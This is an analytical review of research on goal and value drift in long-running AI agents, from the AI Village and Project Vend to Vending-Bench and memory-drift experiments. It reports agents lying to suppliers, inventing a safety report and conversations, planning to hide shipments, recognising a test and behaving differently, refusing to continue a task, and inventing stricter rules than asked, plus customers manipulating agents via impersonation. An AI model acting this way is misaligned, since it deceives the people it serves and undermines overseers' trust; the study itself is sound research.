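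In the same August post, the organizers write more broadly that "many agents have shown goal drift over time," and name Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 as the most notable examples. Like Menon and colleagues, they use the term for behavior that departs from the assigned goal. DeepSeek, for instance, tries to recruit other agents to its own schemes. The organizers would have to compare DeepSeek's early and later behavior on similar goals to show that this tendency grew.

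The post contains another possible case of change through memory. Luna, one of several GPT-5.6 models, had the goal of reaching out to other AI agents. It filled its memory with rules it had made up against messaging or bothering anyone, which were stricter than anything in its prompt. Deleting those rules from a copy of Luna would show whether they caused its reluctance. The organizers saw similar self-imposed limits in the other GPT-5.6 agents, which suggests that the rules may come from a caution these models already had before the deployment.

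### A second copy of Claude Opus 4.5

In their February review, the organizers call the Village's events "existence proofs," meaning that the events show what agents can do but are not controlled measurements. Each model had one instance with one memory, so observers could not distinguish a model's traits from the effects of that instance's history. The organizers warn that another run might have turned out entirely differently.

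The organizers have rerun parts of the Village under other conditions. In one contest, agents competed to play as many games as possible, announced which ones they were beating, and copied each other's choices. When the organizers repeated the contest without the shared chat, agents stayed with the first game they found. The organizers also gave a few of the Village's goals to single agents, which typically did about as well as the whole group. These reruns measured strategy and performance, but the same method could show whether an agent's honesty or persistence depends on the other agents around it.

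The Village came closest to replicating an agent when it added a second Claude Opus 4.5. The organizers ran it in a scaffold based on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to find out whether their own scaffold was holding models back. Binksmith reports that they noticed no major difference in competence between the two agents over four months.

Agents can be equally competent but behave differently in other ways. According to Gemini's profile page, the Opus 4.5 agent in the Village's own scaffold sent 6.1 chat messages an hour, and the one in the Claude Code scaffold sent 8.2. The first gave other agents 0.3 more instructions an hour than it received, while the second gave 0.2 fewer. Of the 16 agents listed, only DeepSeek-V3.2 gave more instructions relative to the number it received than the first Opus agent did, and most matched or exceeded the second on this measure.

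These figures are rough. The page lists Gemini 2.5 Pro at 21 messages an hour in one place and 1.6 in another, so the comparison probably covers a shorter period or counts messages differently. Even if the difference between the two Opus agents is real, it could come from the scaffold, their separate memories or chance.

Their experiences differed, because the Claude Code version went through an episode that its counterpart did not. During a game in which some agents were secretly saboteurs, the other agents voted out the Claude Code version after a technical failure. The staff explained the next day that the failure had been real, but the agents kept to their decision, and one recorded in its memory that the Claude Code version had been "falsely claiming platform issues," Kozobarich writes.

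The organizers could have used the pair to test for drift by giving both agents the same probes at the start and end of the four months. If both had changed in the same way, the likely cause would be something they shared, such as their goals, the other agents in the Village or a model update. If they had started alike and then diverged, their memories would be a more likely cause, which the organizers could have checked by swapping memories between copies. Even with probes, the two agents would not count as independent runs, because they were in the same Village and could influence each other.

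## Agents that run real shops

Shops are good places to look for value drift for two reasons. An agent that runs a shop keeps the same goal, to make a profit, for as long as the shop stays open, whereas the AI Village's agents usually got a new goal every Monday. The shop agent also makes choices that cost money, such as setting prices and granting refunds, so researchers don't have to rely on what it writes about itself. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, put agents in charge of office vending machines in 2025 and of a store and a café in 2026. It wanted to know whether the agents could do the work, and its staff often stepped in when they couldn't.

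### A month in Anthropic's office

The first phase of Project Vend lasted about a month in the spring of 2025. An agent called Claudius, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, sold snacks and drinks from a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. It chose the stock, set prices and answered customers on the office Slack. Andon Labs restocked the shop and, without revealing it to the agent, also acted as the wholesaler.

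The shop lost money. The steepest drop in Anthropic's published graph of Claudius's net worth came from the purchase of many metal cubes, which Claudius priced below what it had paid. An employee had asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others had made similar requests, and Claudius had quoted prices without researching them.

A shop's falling balance does not by itself show that its agent is getting worse. An agent that makes bad deals at a constant rate also loses money every week, and a single large purchase can cause a sudden drop. To look for change, a researcher would compare the first and last weeks' profit margins on something the shop sold throughout, such as canned drinks.

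Some of Claudius's losses had nothing to do with generosity. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. An agent that had come to put customers' pleasure above profit would still have had reason to sell the Irn-Bru, so poor business judgment explains that mistake better than a change in values does.

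The discounts look more like a matter of values, but they show Claudius returning to its earlier behavior rather than drifting away from it. After an employee questioned the staff discount, Claudius announced that it would eliminate discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Anthropic suspects that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. The new policy may also have dropped out of Claudius's notes, since Anthropic describes memory as a substantial challenge in this phase.

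### An agent that claimed to be a person

On the afternoon of March 31, 2025, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah. When a real Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claudius replied irritably and threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their products itself, wearing a blue blazer and red tie. When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

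The episode ended after Claudius noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes described a meeting with security, which never took place, where it supposedly learned that someone had modified it, as a joke, to believe it was a person. Claudius gave employees this explanation and went back to work. Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode or how the agent recovered. The company mentions that parts of the setup were somewhat deceptive. For instance, Claudius had been using Slack, but its instructions described email.

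The episode started one afternoon and ended the next day, which is too short to count as value drift. It also began with false beliefs, first about Sarah and then about Claudius itself, and much of the odd behavior followed from them. For example, Claudius's belief that it had a body could explain why it offered to deliver a drink. The threat to replace Andon Labs comes closest to a change in values, because it concerns how the agent treats a partner that corrects it, but Claudius apparently believed that Andon Labs was denying a real conversation.

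A lasting change in Claudius would have appeared in decisions unrelated to the blazer. Its notes now contained a false story that someone had tampered with it, and repeatedly reading this story might have made it less trusting. Weeks later, it might have paid extra to avoid Andon Labs or ignored staff who corrected a price. Anthropic could have tested this by giving the same correction to copies of Claudius with the notes from March 30 and copies with the notes from April 2. Anthropic reports that Claudius returned to normal operation and stopped claiming to be a person, but this doesn't show whether it trusted Andon Labs as much as before.

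### Many changes at once in phase two

By December 2025, when Anthropic reported on the second phase, Claudius had mostly stopped having weeks with a negative profit margin, but Anthropic had changed almost everything about the shop in the meantime.

| What changed | What it could have done on its own |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5 replaced 3.7 Sonnet | Improved Claudius's business judgment |
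| New tools showed what each item had cost and kept track of customers and orders | Prevented accidental sales below cost |
| New instructions told Claudius to research prices and delivery times before quoting them | Raised prices |
| A managing agent, Seymour Cash, set sales targets and ruled on financial requests | Reduced discounts |
| A second new agent, Clothius, took over custom merchandise | Added profitable products |
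| Machines opened in New York and London, along with a second one in San Francisco | Brought in new customers |
| Anthropic's staff grew tired of pressing for deals | Reduced requests for discounts |

If each of the seven rows had only an old and a new state, there would be 2⁷, or 128, possible versions of the shop. Comparing the two phases would, at best, compare two of them. But the phases aren't two fixed versions, because Anthropic says it kept changing the setup throughout and that there is no clean line between them.

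Anthropic's staff, who watched the shop closely, count the forced price checks among the most effective changes and doubt that the managing agent, Seymour Cash, was any use. These judgments are informed but untested. With shops in three cities, the company could have tested the agent's effect by introducing it in one shop a month before the others and changing nothing else.

Seymour Cash's tenure also shows how a single measure of a shop's strictness can mislead. After Seymour arrived, the shop gave about 80% fewer discounts and half as many free items, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour denied more than 100 of Claudius's requests for leniency toward a customer but approved about eight times as many.

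Suppose the shop gave 100 discounts of $1 and ten refunds of $5 before the change, a total of $150. Afterward it gave 20 discounts and 30 refunds of the same amounts, a total of $170. A researcher who counted only discounts would report that the agents had become far less generous, although they were giving away more money.

### Customers who learn to bargain

The last row of the table describes a change in the agent's situation that is easy to mistake for a change in the agent itself. Anthropic's staff tried to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could chat with it. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, reports more than one such attempt on most days at every location. Customers learn from these attempts, and in a shared chat they can watch each other succeed.

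Suppose an agent always grants 10% of polite requests for a discount and 50% of requests from customers who keep pushing. In the first month, one request in ten comes from a persistent customer, so the agent grants 14% overall. By the third month, word has spread and six in ten requests come from persistent customers, so it grants 34%. The agent looks more than twice as generous in the sales log, even though it still responds to each kind of customer as it did at the start.

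Discounts can also fall because customers ask for fewer of them. In phase two, Anthropic's staff tired of asking Claudius for deals and moved on to other tricks, such as trying to buy gold bars below their market value. Claudius would therefore have granted fewer discounts even if it had been just as easy to persuade as before.

A change of customers could quickly undo the apparent progress. Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters try Claudius in the setups from both phases. The reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire inventory, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), and Futurism reports that the test ended after three weeks. The Journal's shop was the closest Project Vend came to a second run, but its customers were different, so it is a poor measure of how much two identical shops would differ by chance.

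### When a customer changes the agent

Customers can also have a lasting effect on an agent's behavior. At one of the seven machines, a customer asked an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 to include a trust score and a business score in every message. The agent then rated other customers as well, and seemed to Andon Labs to focus far more on the scores than on profit. During a "Happy Hour" promotion, it gave a customer 10 out of 10 on both scores while selling him $50,000 in store credit for $1,000. It offered another customer a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. The agent estimated that the goods it had promised would cost about $493,000, against revenue of $40.

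This is a stronger candidate for a changed value than the identity episode, because a goal that one customer gave the agent seems to have affected its sales to other people. But the agent may have just added scores to deals it would have made anyway. Offering the same deals to a copy of the agent without the scoring rule would show whether the rule affected its decisions.

The agent's reaction to a reminder suggests that it had not abandoned the goal of making a profit. When someone asked whether the promotion was financially viable, the agent wrote to Andon Labs for guidance and eventually canceled orders. Andon Labs finds that reminding its agents of the profit goal generally helps them keep pursuing it. But a reminder is also a new instruction, which an agent might follow even if its priorities had changed.

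Andon Labs reports that many models used increasingly grandiose language as they talked to themselves and each other. One managing agent wrote pages about a "nuclear payment apocalypse" when the staff, who processed refunds by hand, did not respond for about half an hour. In Project Vend, Claudius and Seymour Cash sometimes chatted through the night about "eternal transcendence," until Anthropic mostly solved the problem with more forceful prompts.

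Andon Labs gives examples of the trend but no weekly counts. It saw no agent seize power or otherwise act on its talk of empires, although in extreme cases the perceived urgency kept agents from using their tools efficiently. The language therefore shows that the agents' style, and perhaps their sense of urgency, escalated, but it isn't evidence that they came to want an empire.

### Luna and the employee who was late

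In 2026 Andon Labs moved from vending machines to businesses with employees. It gave an agent called Luna a three-year lease in San Francisco, $100,000 and a corporate card. This Luna is unrelated to the AI Village agent of the same name. *The AI store manager fired its first human* (Stan, 2026) identifies the model as Claude Sonnet 4.6. Luna designed the store, chose stock such as books and candles, and hired the staff. The store, Andon Market, opened on April 1.

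In July Luna decided to dismiss an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Perrigo (2026) covered the dismissal for TIME in August in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*, and Andon Labs called it the first known case of an AI boss firing a person. Luna had tolerated the lateness for months, so its decision could look like a manager growing harsher with experience.

According to a summary of the TIME article in 凤凰网's *全球首例：人类员工因23个班次迟到17次被“AI老板”开除* (2026), Luna had written an employee handbook that later disappeared from its working memory. It noticed that a worker had been late 17 times in 23 shifts only after an Andon Labs employee asked it to find and review the handbook. Luna first recommended a formal warning. It chose dismissal after staff said they had already spoken to the worker several times without success, and a person had to deliver the news.

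Luna changed its recommendation within one exchange, as it received new information. Its earlier leniency is harder to explain, because either lost memory or a preference for leniency would have produced it.

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, offers memory as the explanation. Luna went from doing nothing to recommending a warning after it reread the handbook, which supports him. If the handbook required a formal warning before dismissal, Luna was applying its own rules as soon as it had reread them.

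Other evidence points to a preference for leniency. According to TechFeed's summary of Andon Labs' findings, Luna and the agent running its Stockholm café approved all 26 requests for time off and never issued a warning over 27 unexcused late arrivals. Luna's employees recalled that it had told them not to worry too much about being late, which forgetting a handbook doesn't by itself explain. In Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026), an employee who had worked there since the opening called it "the easiest job I've ever had."

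Reports conflict on whether Luna issued the earlier warnings, which could help settle the question. Stan writes that Luna had issued warnings and arranged extra training for months. But Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* reports that an Andon Labs employee had to tell Luna about the previous warnings. If Luna issued them, it knew about the lateness, chose mild responses and must later have forgotten them. If its human colleagues issued them, Luna may never have connected one late arrival with the next.

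A preference for leniency would be drift only if Luna had once been stricter. The only evidence of that is the handbook, which shows the rules Luna wrote but not how Luna treated a real person. Managers often write firmer rules than they enforce, and a model could do the same on its first day. The café's agent was just as lenient although it ran on a different company's model, which suggests a common cause, such as developers training models to be agreeable, rather than something in Luna's own history.

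The same agreeableness could explain the dismissal. Stan reports that Andon Labs asked Luna whether the employee was still a good fit, which is a leading question. LobsterBlog argues that Luna complied only after a manager had made clear that they wanted the employee dismissed. That may overstate the pressure, but an agent that tends to please whoever is talking to it would be lenient with an employee who asks for a day off and then agree with a manager who seems to want the employee gone.

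Andon Labs could test these explanations on copies of Luna from before the reminder. All the copies would receive the handbook and the attendance record, some with a neutral request to decide what to do and others from a manager who praises the employee. If lost memory was the cause, both groups should follow the handbook. If Luna prefers leniency, both should choose something milder than the handbook prescribes. If Luna was being agreeable, only the copies that hear the manager's praise should be milder.

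The store's finances don't show how lenient its manager was. Petersson thinks that lenient management and poor business judgment may both have contributed to its losses. The balance fell by $38,814 in five months, to $61,186. The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* puts the rent at $7,500 a month, or $37,500 over the same period. If Andon Labs paid the rent from this account, the rent alone would nearly equal the fall, however strict or lenient the manager was.

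### Mona's napkins

The café in Stockholm is a clearer case of forgetting. Its agent, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini and has handled hiring and supplies since the spring of 2026, while human baristas make the coffee. *An AI Agent Runs This Experimental Swedish Café* lists orders for 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits, far more than a tiny café needs. According to Andon Labs, Mona ordered too much because it forgets past orders once they no longer fit in its context window.

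If the café uses one box of napkins a month but the record of each order disappears after a week, an agent that sees no napkins on order may buy another box every week. It would then buy about four times what the café needs, even though its estimate of that need never changed.

A change in values is an implausible explanation for Mona's repeat napkin orders. If Mona reordered because it had lost track of earlier orders, the repeats should stop once the scaffold keeps a list of recent orders in the prompt, which is easy to test. If they continued, the cause would have to be something else, such as a poor sense of quantity.

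Some of Mona's strange orders reflect a poor understanding of kitchens, and an agent with a perfect memory of its orders could have made them too. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of the first week of inventory, when Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the baristas pointed this out, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches because fresh ones kept spoiling.

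The baristas put the oddest purchases on a shelf that customers could see and called it the "Hall of Shame." A count of the items on it over time would mix forgotten orders with bad ideas, and it could also rise just because nobody threw anything out.

### Failures that no test had listed

These businesses were not designed to detect drift, but running them revealed problems that a designed test would probably have missed. Claudius and Seymour Cash were ready to agree on a price for onions months before delivery, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius tried to hire a customer as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It also mistook a vote on Seymour's name for a vote on who should run the business, and announced that an employee named Mihir had been elected chief executive.

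The problems at the other shops were just as hard to foresee. At one vending machine, people created Slack profiles identical to an Andon Labs employee's and persuaded the agent to offer MacBooks for $5. Another agent invented a safety inspection report when asked for one that didn't exist. Luna approved a schedule with seven working days in a row, which may break California labor law. Mona often messaged baristas outside working hours, which is frowned upon in Swedish workplaces.

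The agents' decisions affected real people, but Andon Labs limited the potential harm. Fortune (2026) reports that the company itself formally employs the San Francisco staff and guarantees their pay. The Stockholm café passed an inspection by Sweden's labor authorities. At the vending machines, a person had to approve purchases, which prevented anyone from receiving a MacBook for $5.

These safeguards make it harder to study drift. According to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, Andon Labs said its managers step in only when the agent makes an illegal or unethical decision. But the company also stepped in when the agent tolerated a late employee, which is neither illegal nor unethical. Each intervention or reminder changes what the agent knows and may stop a gradual change before anyone can measure it.

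### What each shop lacked

None of the published accounts describes a shop with a frozen control, an independent second run and a measure that stayed the same throughout.

| Shop | Frozen control | Replicate | Fixed measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, phase one | None | None | Net worth, which one bad purchase could dominate |
| Project Vend, phase two | None | More locations, but with different customers and a changing setup | Profits and counts of discounts, while the customers changed |
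| Andon Labs' vending machines | None | Seven machines, but in different offices and on six models | A daily question about the agent's goals |
| Andon Market | None reported | None reported | Bank balance |
| Stockholm café | None reported | None reported | None reported |

The vending machine agent received a scheduled prompt each day to reflect on its goals and actions, which is the closest these deployments come to a usable probe of value drift. Andon Labs used the answers to look for misbehavior and did not publish them as a series. Such a series would show whether the agent's description of its goals changed from week to week, but not whether its choices did.

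The daily question about goals may also have affected the agents. Andon Labs found that reminders about profit improved the agents' behavior, and the question may have worked as a mild reminder that kept them closer to their original goals. Measuring this effect would have required a second agent that didn't receive the daily message.

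## Repeatable experiments on the same mechanisms

Andon Labs also runs a simulated shop, which it can repeatedly restart from the same state. Other researchers have built experiments that change only an agent's memory, or only the conversation it can see. These studies have the repeated runs and comparison groups that the real shops lacked, but they test agents over much shorter histories.

### A vending machine that can start over

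*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave an agent $500 and a vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The agent emailed wholesalers, stocked the machine and set prices. GPT-4o wrote the wholesalers' replies, and a formula calculated each day's sales from the prices, the weather, the day of the week and random noise. The simulated customers could not haggle or learn from one another, which removed one of the main complications of Project Vend.

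The researchers ran each of nine models five times, for up to 2,000 messages a run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with the highest average net worth, $2,218, but in its worst run it sold nothing and finished with $476. Gemini 1.5 Flash did well once and failed within a few days in its other four runs. A person who tried the task once, for five hours, finished with $844. An observer who saw only one run of Claude 3.5 Sonnet could have concluded either that it ran a shop well or that it couldn't run one at all, depending on the run.

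Most breakdowns began when the agent tried to stock the machine on the morning of the delivery date given in a supplier's email, before the goods had arrived. It then treated the resulting error as a crisis. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime, and refused to continue its mission. Claude 3.5 Haiku threatened a supplier with legal action on one second's notice.

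Claude's refusal followed from a false belief that the business no longer existed, though it looks like an abandoned goal. In one run, Gemini 2.0 Flash went back to work after correcting a similar belief. It had announced that its business had failed, and some 700 messages later it was begging for something else to do. About 110 messages after that, it noticed from the date on an email that it had tried to stock the goods before they arrived. It then restocked the machine and made some sales, much as Gemini 2.5 Pro returned to the AI Village's goals after testing its connection.

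### Did full memory cause the breakdowns?

The agents could see only the latest 30,000 tokens (word fragments) of their history, plus any notes they chose to look up. Backlund and Petersson checked whether agents stopped selling when this 30,000-token window filled. The table gives averages for five of the nine models.

| Model | Days until sales stopped | Days until memory was full |
|---|---|---|
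| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | 86 | 52 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 111 |

Across all nine models, the correlation between the two was only 0.167. Backlund and Petersson concluded that growing input could not be the only cause of the decline.

The correlation is weak support for that conclusion because it depends on one model. Without Gemini 2.0 Pro, the correlation is 0.81. Even that wouldn't show that full memory causes breakdowns, because an agent that uses fewer messages a day both fills its memory later and gets through more days before its 2,000 messages run out.

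The timing is better evidence that forgetting was not the main problem. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling, on average, well before their context windows filled, so they had not yet lost any history. The researchers also ran GPT-4o mini five times at each of three window sizes (10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens). The agents with larger windows did worse, but they should have done better if lost information were the main cause. Forgetting may still explain some of the later failures, because a full window keeps dropping old messages.

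### Newer scores and an agent that recognized the test

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* extends the original simulation to a full year and adds suppliers that overcharge or go out of business, late deliveries, and customers who demand refunds. The score is the agent's bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. By mid-November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had reached $16,484 and GPT-6 Astra $15,515, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Both are far below the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could earn, as cited in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

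Runs of the same model still differ. An earlier version of the leaderboard listed GPT-6 Astra's range as ±$1,074, or 7% of its score, and Claude Opus 5's as ±$2,094, or 19%. Andon Labs does not define these ranges there, but if they are standard errors of a five-run average, individual runs vary by more than twice as much. Either way, Claude Opus 5's lead of $245 over Claude Opus 4.7 could easily be chance.

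*AutoVend* (2026) lists newer simulations of supermarkets and online stores. It notes that final outcomes alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail, so researchers also have to look at what the agents did during each run.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) measures lying in six runs of each model. To exclude honest mistakes, Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the agent's context window at the time, or if the agent's reasoning showed that it had made the number up. On day 200 of one run, Claude Opus 5.5 lied to a new supplier about what it had been paying. It told the same kind of lie on day 6 of another run, so the later lie alone doesn't show that months of hard bargaining changed its behavior. To find drift, a researcher would need to compare the share of negotiations with a lie in the early and late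 months of all six runs.

A model can recognize a simulation as a test, a weakness that real shops don't have. Claude Fable 5.2, which ranked twelfth with $9,628, did so and recalled details of the paper describing the test. 新智元 reports that the model treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It placed only small orders and paid 40% more than necessary for the same goods, although Andon Labs said that caution explained only part of its low score.

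An agent's suspicion could also grow during a run, as more events look staged. It might then behave differently in the eighth month than in the first only because it had become surer that the shop wasn't real. A researcher could mistake this for value drift, even though the same agent might not change at all in a real shop.

### A trading agent with two goals

Vending-Bench repeats whole runs but doesn't control what changes within them. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, presented at the 2025 AIES conference on AI, ethics and society, Arike, Donoway and colleagues used a simulation that let them change one thing at a time. An agent managed a stock portfolio with an assigned goal, either to maximize profit or to minimize carbon emissions. The researchers divided the stocks into two groups, so that buying for one goal meant neglecting the other. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet,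 Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 random seeds per condition.

They scored drift by comparing each run with a baseline run in which nothing pulled the agent away from its goal:

drift = share of budget spent on the goal in the baseline − share spent on it in the test

If the agent spends 80% of its budget on low-emission stocks in the baseline and 60% in the test, its drift is 0.2. When the test share is higher than the baseline share, the researchers record zero instead of a negative number. Random variation alone can therefore produce a small positive average. If half the test runs were 0.1 above the baseline and half were 0.1 below it, the average drift would be 0.05, even though the agent had not changed.

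Most of the reported effects are too large for this to matter. In one test, agents were assigned either to maximize profit or to reduce emissions, while emails and news articles urged them toward the other goal for 30 trading quarters. With a simply worded prompt, drift scores were 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit agents and 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions agents. Telling the agents that the assigned goal was their "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every case, so some of the original drift may have come from agents treating the goal as one consideration among several.

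The researchers also tested whether an agent would adopt a temporary goal as a permanent one, a failure known as intrinsification. The agent first had to earn money as a step toward reducing emissions, then return to reducing emissions. Drift generally increased with the length of the profit phase, and GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet resumed buying the right stocks in all 240 simulations, but in the hardest version it often failed to sell the wrong ones.

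The researchers then altered the agent's history to find out why longer profit phases caused more drift.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Replaced the profit phase with a single repeated token, keeping its length | Much less drift for nearly every model |
| Replaced the agent's own messages and trades with random text | Drift increased with the amount of random text |
| Had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini continue each other's histories | Each moved toward the other's level of drift, but mostly not by a significant amount |
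| Emptied the context window but kept the portfolio | Drift no longer increased with the length of the profit phase |

The last row is the most useful for studying long-running agents because it resembles the same-day memory comparison. The agent still held all the stocks it had bought for profit, and the only difference was that it couldn't see its own past trades. Under that condition, a longer profit phase did no more harm than a shorter one. This suggests that the trend came from the agent's history rather than from a more complicated portfolio.

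Arike and colleagues suggest that agents tend to continue whatever pattern appears in their history. The random-text test is weaker support for this than it looks, because an agent that copies gibberish can't place a trade and so receives the maximum drift score regardless of its goal. The researchers call the result only suggestive, since most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

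All four models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current agents. Menon and colleagues found in a similar trading job that newer models mostly resisted direct pressure but could still follow the example of another agent that had strayed when given its transcript. In both studies the influence came from text in the context window. Neither study ran an agent long enough to show whether the influence would last through months of context summaries.

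### Why MEMDRIFT includes uneventful memories

Persistent memory can have a similar effect when it is unrelated to the task. Dabas and colleagues built MEMDRIFT for their experiment on users' personal habits. It has 105 scenarios, three for each combination of five habits and seven professional fields. In one, the agent remembers that a user likes to skim novels and then has to merge a large product catalog. The scenario tests whether the agent chooses a quick check of the data instead of a comprehensive one.

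Across eight models, the rate of worsened settings was 0.38 to 0.83 with memories that revealed the habit, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral memories.

The neutral memories are mundane episodes from the user's life, matched to the habit memories in length, format and level of detail. They control for the longer prompt and for chance, which could look like an effect because the researchers counted only changes for the worse. Subtracting the rate of worse settings in the neutral condition leaves an effect of 0.33 to 0.78 that comes from what the memories are about. The trading experiment had no equivalent condition to show how much drift random variation could produce.

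One remaining explanation is shared vocabulary, because a memory that mentions being quick might make the word "quick" more likely in a setting. Dabas and colleagues tested this by giving each scenario the habit memories from another one, with no words in common. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 85% of the original effect. GPT-5.4 kept only 41%, so more than half of its effect depended on how closely the memories fit the scenario.

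The agents might have believed they were doing what the user wanted, which would be a mistake about the user rather than a change in their own priorities. An instruction to ignore irrelevant memories lowered GPT-5.4's rate of worse settings from 0.50 to 0.33, still far above its neutral rate of 0.07. A simple misunderstanding should have been easier to correct, but the result doesn't show that the model had come to value speed or thrift for its own sake.

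The experiment also can't show that agents acquire such memories on their own, because the researchers planted them. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write the scenarios and revise them over four attempts to make GPT-5.2 drift as much as possible. In a more realistic version, ordinary memory software chose what to store from simulated conversations. It often dropped the personal context, so a remark about cheap holidays could become a general instruction to save money. This shows how a harmless remark might turn into a rule, but the researchers still scripted the conversations to reveal the habit.

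Andon Labs reports that during Vending-Bench, Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments from suppliers. Nobody planted this note, which could have made later concealment more likely or merely recorded what Grok would have done anyway. Researchers could find out which by running copies of the agent with and without the note.

### Thirteen agents on the same island

In October 2026, another experiment tracked memories that agents had written themselves. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put Claude Opus 4.7, running in Claude Code, on a simulated island with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agent could walk, jump, and carry or throw objects, but had no task. The researchers ran thirteen copies separately from the same starting state, for thirty hours each.

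Every hour, the researchers cleared the agent's context and reset the island to its original state. Only the agent's files, including its notes and programs, carried over. The model and prompt stayed the same, so any lasting change in the agent's behavior had to come through those files.

The agents built towers, invented sports, tested the physics of their world and drew pictures with the cubes, but each spent its time differently. Agent 9 experimented with throwing techniques in the first half of its run and spent most of the second half laying out patterns and constellations. Agent 12 drew patterns for most of its run and never stepped onto a raised platform. A report on either agent alone could have presented its habits as typical of the model.

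Agent 12 may have preferred drawing, or it may never have learned to climb. It was the only one of the thirteen agents that did not record how to combine a jump with a forward move, which other agents used to reach high ground. Adding those instructions to a copy of its notes would help show whether it preferred drawing or lacked the skill to climb. Agent 9 knew how to climb, so its switch to patterns is more likely to reflect a changed preference, although it may just have run out of other things to try.

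Cloos and colleagues did alter the agents' memories when testing skills. After the thirty hours, they gave experienced agents and newcomers four measurable goals, such as building the tallest possible tower in a fixed time. The experienced agents generally did better. Removing the notes on a technique made an agent worse at the goal that required it, and removing a false belief improved performance. These tests show that memories an agent writes when it has no assigned task can change what it does later. However, they measured the agent's competence, not what it chose to do when given the freedom.

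The researchers also tested how much the agents' behavior depended on the setup. The original agents had a file describing them as curious and easily bored, which alone could have encouraged them to keep changing activities. Five more agents ran without this file and with a shorter system prompt. Another five used GPT-5.5 in Codex, and five used Kimi K2.6 in Kimi Code. These last two groups differed from the original agents in both the model and much of the scaffold, so either could explain a difference in behavior.

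The larger number of runs is a clear improvement on the agent towns. With thirteen runs of one type and five of another, there are 8,568 ways to assign the labels, so a permutation test could give a p-value as low as 0.0002 if the two groups didn't overlap.

### How often would this happen in ordinary use?

Together, the experiments show that an agent's history and memory can change its choices while its weights stay the same. To estimate how often this harms a deployed agent, a researcher would need to know how many agents acquire a harmful memory, how many of their decisions it could affect, and how much it changes those decisions.

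MEMDRIFT measures only how much such a memory changes a decision, in scenarios chosen to make the change large. The share of all decisions that get worse also depends on how many agents acquire such a memory and how many of their decisions it could affect. Suppose the memory worsens half of the decisions it could affect. If half of all agents acquire one, and it could affect a fifth of their decisions, 5% of all decisions get worse. If only one agent in 100 acquires one, and it could affect one decision in 50, 0.01% get worse.

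Dabas and colleagues scanned 6,062 publicly available tools and flagged 10% as having settings that personal memories might influence. They induced drift in 84% of a sample of 50 flagged tools and 6% of a sample of 50 others, which suggests that about 14% of all the tools are susceptible. But they had tailored the memories to the tools, and they describe the rate of drift in ordinary deployments as an open problem.

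Memory also has much less time to build up in the experiments than in the longest deployments. A simulated year in Vending-Bench 2 takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Gemini 2.5 Pro took 358,414 actions in about 19 months in the AI Village, an average of 3,000 to 6,000 actions every five to ten days.

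## Measuring values when the agent's tasks keep changing

In the longest deployments, an agent's work changes along with its memory. A useful measure of its values has to mean the same thing in June as in March, even if the agent has a new goal, new customers or a new prompt. Researchers have mostly used five kinds of measure in long runs, and a change in the agent's situation can change the results of each one even when the agent's values stay the same.

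| Measure | What goes in | What comes out | What could move it without a change in values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden acts | Logged actions, or text that matches a keyword | A count or a rate | Fewer neighbors to steal from, or new rules |
| Profit | Sales, costs and the bank balance | A sum of money | Higher rent, an allowance or pushier customers |
| Text similarity | The agent's messages | A score for how alike they are | A new project with its own vocabulary |
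| Ratings by another model | Transcripts and a list of categories | A label or grade for each passage | A task that is harder to judge |
| Self-description | Diaries, interviews or identity files | Statements about goals and character | A new audience, or new instructions about who the agent is |

### Six agents with a living to earn

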